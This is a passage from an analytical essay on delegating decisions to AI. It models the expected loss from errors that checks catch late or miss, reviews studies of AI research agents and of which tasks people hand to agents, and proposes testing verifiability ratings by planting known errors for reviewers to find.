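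Parts that are each correct can also fail when combined. Suppose a program has ten parts that each pass a perfect check, and each pair of parts has an independent 1% chance of not fitting together. Ten parts make 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or 36%. With 20 parts there are 190 pairs, and the chance rises to 85%. Splitting a task more finely can therefore make each part easier to check but the whole less reliable. The SpecBench agents' programs often failed this way.

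Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their discussion of security, where a harmful purpose may become visible only when someone combines the results of harmless-looking subtasks. A delegator therefore also needs to check the assembled result. For software, that check can be another set of tests. For a hire, it is the person's work over the next year or two, which is the same check the employer had before splitting the task.

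Splitting a task doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes either. In the proposed contracts, whoever does the work puts up a bond, and the result stands unless the delegator challenges it within a dispute period. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some errors will surface long after a task is marked complete. These errors hurt the worker's reputation, but the worker no longer owes any money. A dispute period for an early drug approval would have to last years to cover the survival data.

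### How much harm occurs before someone notices

A simple formula can estimate the loss from delegating a class of decisions, if the delegator stops when the first caught error comes to light. The symbols are:

- n: the number of decisions a day
- e: the share of decisions that are wrong
- φ: the probability that a check catches a given error
- t: the number of days between an error and its discovery
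- h: the harm from each error

On average, the system makes 1/φ errors up to and including the first one that a check will catch. Nobody finds out about that error for another t days, during which the system makes n × t more decisions, and n × e × t of them are wrong. The expected loss is therefore about

h(1/φ + n × e × t).

Here are two examples with invented numbers:

| | Moderating online posts | Awarding small grants |
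|---|---|---|
| Decisions (n) | 1,000,000 a day | 10 a year |
| Error rate (e) | 1% | 20% |
| Probability of catching an error (φ) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Delay (t) | 1 day | 5 years |
| Harm per error (h) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Errors up to the first one caught | 1.1 | 5 |
| Errors during the delay | 10,000 | 10 |
| **Expected loss** | **about 100,000** | **about 15,000** |

Moderation is much easier to check, because people catch more of the errors, and sooner. It still loses almost seven times as much, because the system makes 10,000 more errors in the day before anyone notices the first. Delegating in order of verifiability would therefore put moderation first, even though it is the more damaging decision.

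The result depends on the numbers. If moderators found errors within an hour, the loss from moderation would fall to about 4,200. If a bad grant did ten times as much harm, the loss from grants would be 150,000.

The delegator can also start small. Delegating 1,000 posts a day instead of a million cuts the expected loss from moderation to about 111. Cutting the grants to one a year reduces their expected loss only from 15,000 to 6,000, and it would take 25 years on average to reach an error that someone will catch. The expected loss can't fall below h/φ, which is about 11 for moderation and 5,000 for grants, however few decisions the delegator hands over. A verifiability rating therefore seems more useful for choosing what to try on a small scale than what to delegate in full.

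φ also depends on how people check. If reviewers look at 20% of the output, as at the start of HAIF's Tier 3, and catch 90% of the errors in it, φ is 0.18. The system then makes an average of 5.6 errors by the time reviewers catch one, compared with 1.1 under full review. In Huang and colleagues' model of checking effort, a reviewer with little at stake may not check at all.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, errors that are independent and equally harmful, and a delegator who stops for good after one caught error. Few companies would stop moderating posts after a single mistake. If the delegator waits for k caught errors, the first term becomes k/φ. Waiting for 100 caught errors raises the moderation loss only to about 101,000, while waiting for three raises the grant loss to 25,000. If the delegator fixes each caught error and carries on, the errors that no check can catch continue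 indefinitely. When a court wrongly jails a defendant who would have returned to court, φ is close to zero, so the formula sets no limit on the loss.

It also leaves out the errors that people would have made. In the grants example, the AI system makes 75 decisions on average before the delegator stops, 25 up to the first catchable error and 50 during the five-year wait. If human reviewers would have got 15% of those wrong, compared with the AI system's 20%, the extra loss from using AI is 75 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 3,750, but there is no extra loss if they would also have got 20% wrong.

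A verifiability rating can supply φ and the delay t, but the delegator has to supply e, h and the number of decisions. The HAIF matrix includes rough versions of φ, e and h, but not the number of decisions or the delay.

### Does AI do better at work that is easy to check?

Ease of checking could help a delegator in two ways. AI systems may make fewer errors on checkable work (lower e), because developers can train them on it, and people may catch more of the errors that remain (higher φ). Most of the available evidence is about the first effect.

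Axiom's agents formalized the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, which could check every step. By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) relied on human reviewers. Agents were given the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with six days and $3,000 of AI credits for each. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work.

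The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the credits unspent. A repeat of one experiment with a different model and software had nearly all the same problems.

This fits the idea that AI does better where checking is easy, but the two cases also differed in other ways. Axiom's agents had staff to direct them and a published proof to follow, while the research agents worked alone on open questions. Two papers are also a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and developers have since released stronger models.

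A second study complicates the comparison. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anyone with enough computing power can check a new method objectively by training a model with it and measuring the improvement. That was not enough for the AI models to do well, perhaps because each trial was expensive.

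Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, offer a theoretical reason to expect a link. In their economic model, the productivity of AI at a task is

f × D^η,

where D is the amount of useful data, η is between 0 and 1 so that extra data helps less and less, and f differs between tasks. They suggest that f may be higher for tasks that are easier to verify, because doing such a task yields useful data faster. Better performance then leads people to use AI for more of the task, which produces more data.

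This feedback can magnify small differences. In a version of the model where data from one task doesn't help with others, the ratio of data between two automated tasks approaches

(f₁/f₂)^(σ/(1 − ση)),

where σ measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. With σ = 1 and η = 0.5, a task with twice the f ends up with four times the data, and AI becomes four times as productive at it. But as long as σ is below 1/η, AI eventually takes over almost every task. Verifiability would then affect when people automate a task rather than whether they do. The model is a theory, and verifiability is only one possible interpretation of f.

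### Do people delegate checkable work first?

In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) looked at which tasks people have set up AI agents to do. They collected about 888,000 "skill" files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each file contains instructions for an agent to do a particular kind of work. Lee and colleagues measured how similar the files' descriptions were to the tasks in the US occupational database, then averaged the results for each of 748 occupations.

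Across occupations, this measure of delegation has a rank correlation of 0.56 with the RL Feasibility Index. Its correlation with a measure of how much people use the chatbot Claude for the same work is only 0.26. Lee and colleagues suggest that setting up an agent takes effort, so people do it only where AI works reliably.

The 0.56 is a correlation with the whole RL index, and only part of that index is about verifiability. Because the index gives physical tasks a zero, much of the agreement may come from both measures putting roofers near the bottom and programmers near the top. Management analysts have the third-highest delegation score, although it is often hard to tell whether their advice was good. A better test would use only the index's score for verification method and exclude physical tasks.

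People who publish skill files are also technically skilled early adopters, and a file doesn't record how often anyone uses it or whether they check the results. Delegation was lower in the best-paid occupations that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the work is hard to specify in advance or because professionals choose not to hand it over.

AI companies divide work in a similar way. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), their agents write code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The companies may have left these tasks to people because they are the hardest to check, or because AI does them worst.

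### Better performance is not better detection

None of this evidence shows that people catch more errors in the work they delegate. Suppose an AI system gets 2% of decisions wrong on one task and people catch 10% of those errors, leaving 1.8% of its decisions wrong and undetected. On another task it gets 10% wrong and people catch 90% of the errors, leaving 1%. The system makes fewer errors on the first task, but more of them go undetected there than on the second.

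In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents performed poorly, but their failures were fairly easy to detect. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. Reviewers that reject everything would reject good papers too, so the verdicts alone are weak evidence that these papers were bad. But the reviewers also raised many of the specific problems that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so someone who read the reviews would have known that the papers were weak.

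Ordinary peer review may be a less reliable check. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

### Testing a rating with planted errors

Researchers could measure detection directly by planting errors. A study of this kind might work as follows:

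1. Choose 40 classes of decisions. Raters score each class in advance and can't change the scores later.
2. Plant a known error in 50 decisions of each class, mixed in with ordinary work. The people who write the errors haven't seen the ratings, and they copy the kinds of mistakes that AI systems make.
3. Let the usual checks run. Record what share of the errors people catch, how long that takes, what it costs, and how many sound decisions they wrongly reject.
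4. Rank the classes by the share caught and by the delay, then compare these rankings with the one from the ratings.

A supervisor who knows where the errors are would remove any that are about to cause harm.

With 50 errors in a class, the standard error of the share caught is at most about 7 percentage points. If the rank correlation between the ratings and the results were 0.6, the true value could be from about 0.35 to 0.77. The study would therefore need 2,000 planted errors to show that a rating beats chance, and even then it wouldn't measure precisely by how much. The ratings should also beat alternatives that take less effort, such as one manager's guess or HAIF's choice of low, medium or high.

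A second comparison would test the order in which decisions are delegated. Researchers could put the measured φ and t into the loss formula, along with the company's own figures for n, e and h, and measure how much the resulting order differs from the order by verifiability.

Bara recommends planting known errors to measure how many reviewers detect, but HAIF hasn't yet had a field trial. Tomei and Klein Teeselink suggest comparing the RL index with actual automation as a next step. That would show whether companies automate high-scoring tasks, but not whether they notice the mistakes. Lijo's experiment with company briefs measured how many wrong figures a reviewer missed, but it covered only one kind of work, so it couldn't test a ranking.

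Some decisions need a different test. When outcomes are slow to appear, researchers could use old cases and hide the results. For example, reviewers could see only what the FDA knew when it approved a set of cancer drugs, and try to pick out the ones that later failed to extend life. In pretrial detention, researchers have no known cases of wrongly jailed defendants to plant. They could add a false conviction to an invented case file, but this would test only whether people notice factual errors. For a contested decision, they could plant only violations of a named standard.

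Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Having two reviewers separately check the same unaltered work can test this. Suppose the first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, including 18 of the first reviewer's 30. The second reviewer caught 60% of the errors the first found, so their 24 errors are probably about 60% of the total, which would be about 40. If the second reviewer catches 90% of planted errors, the planted ones are too easy. The estimate of 40 will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.
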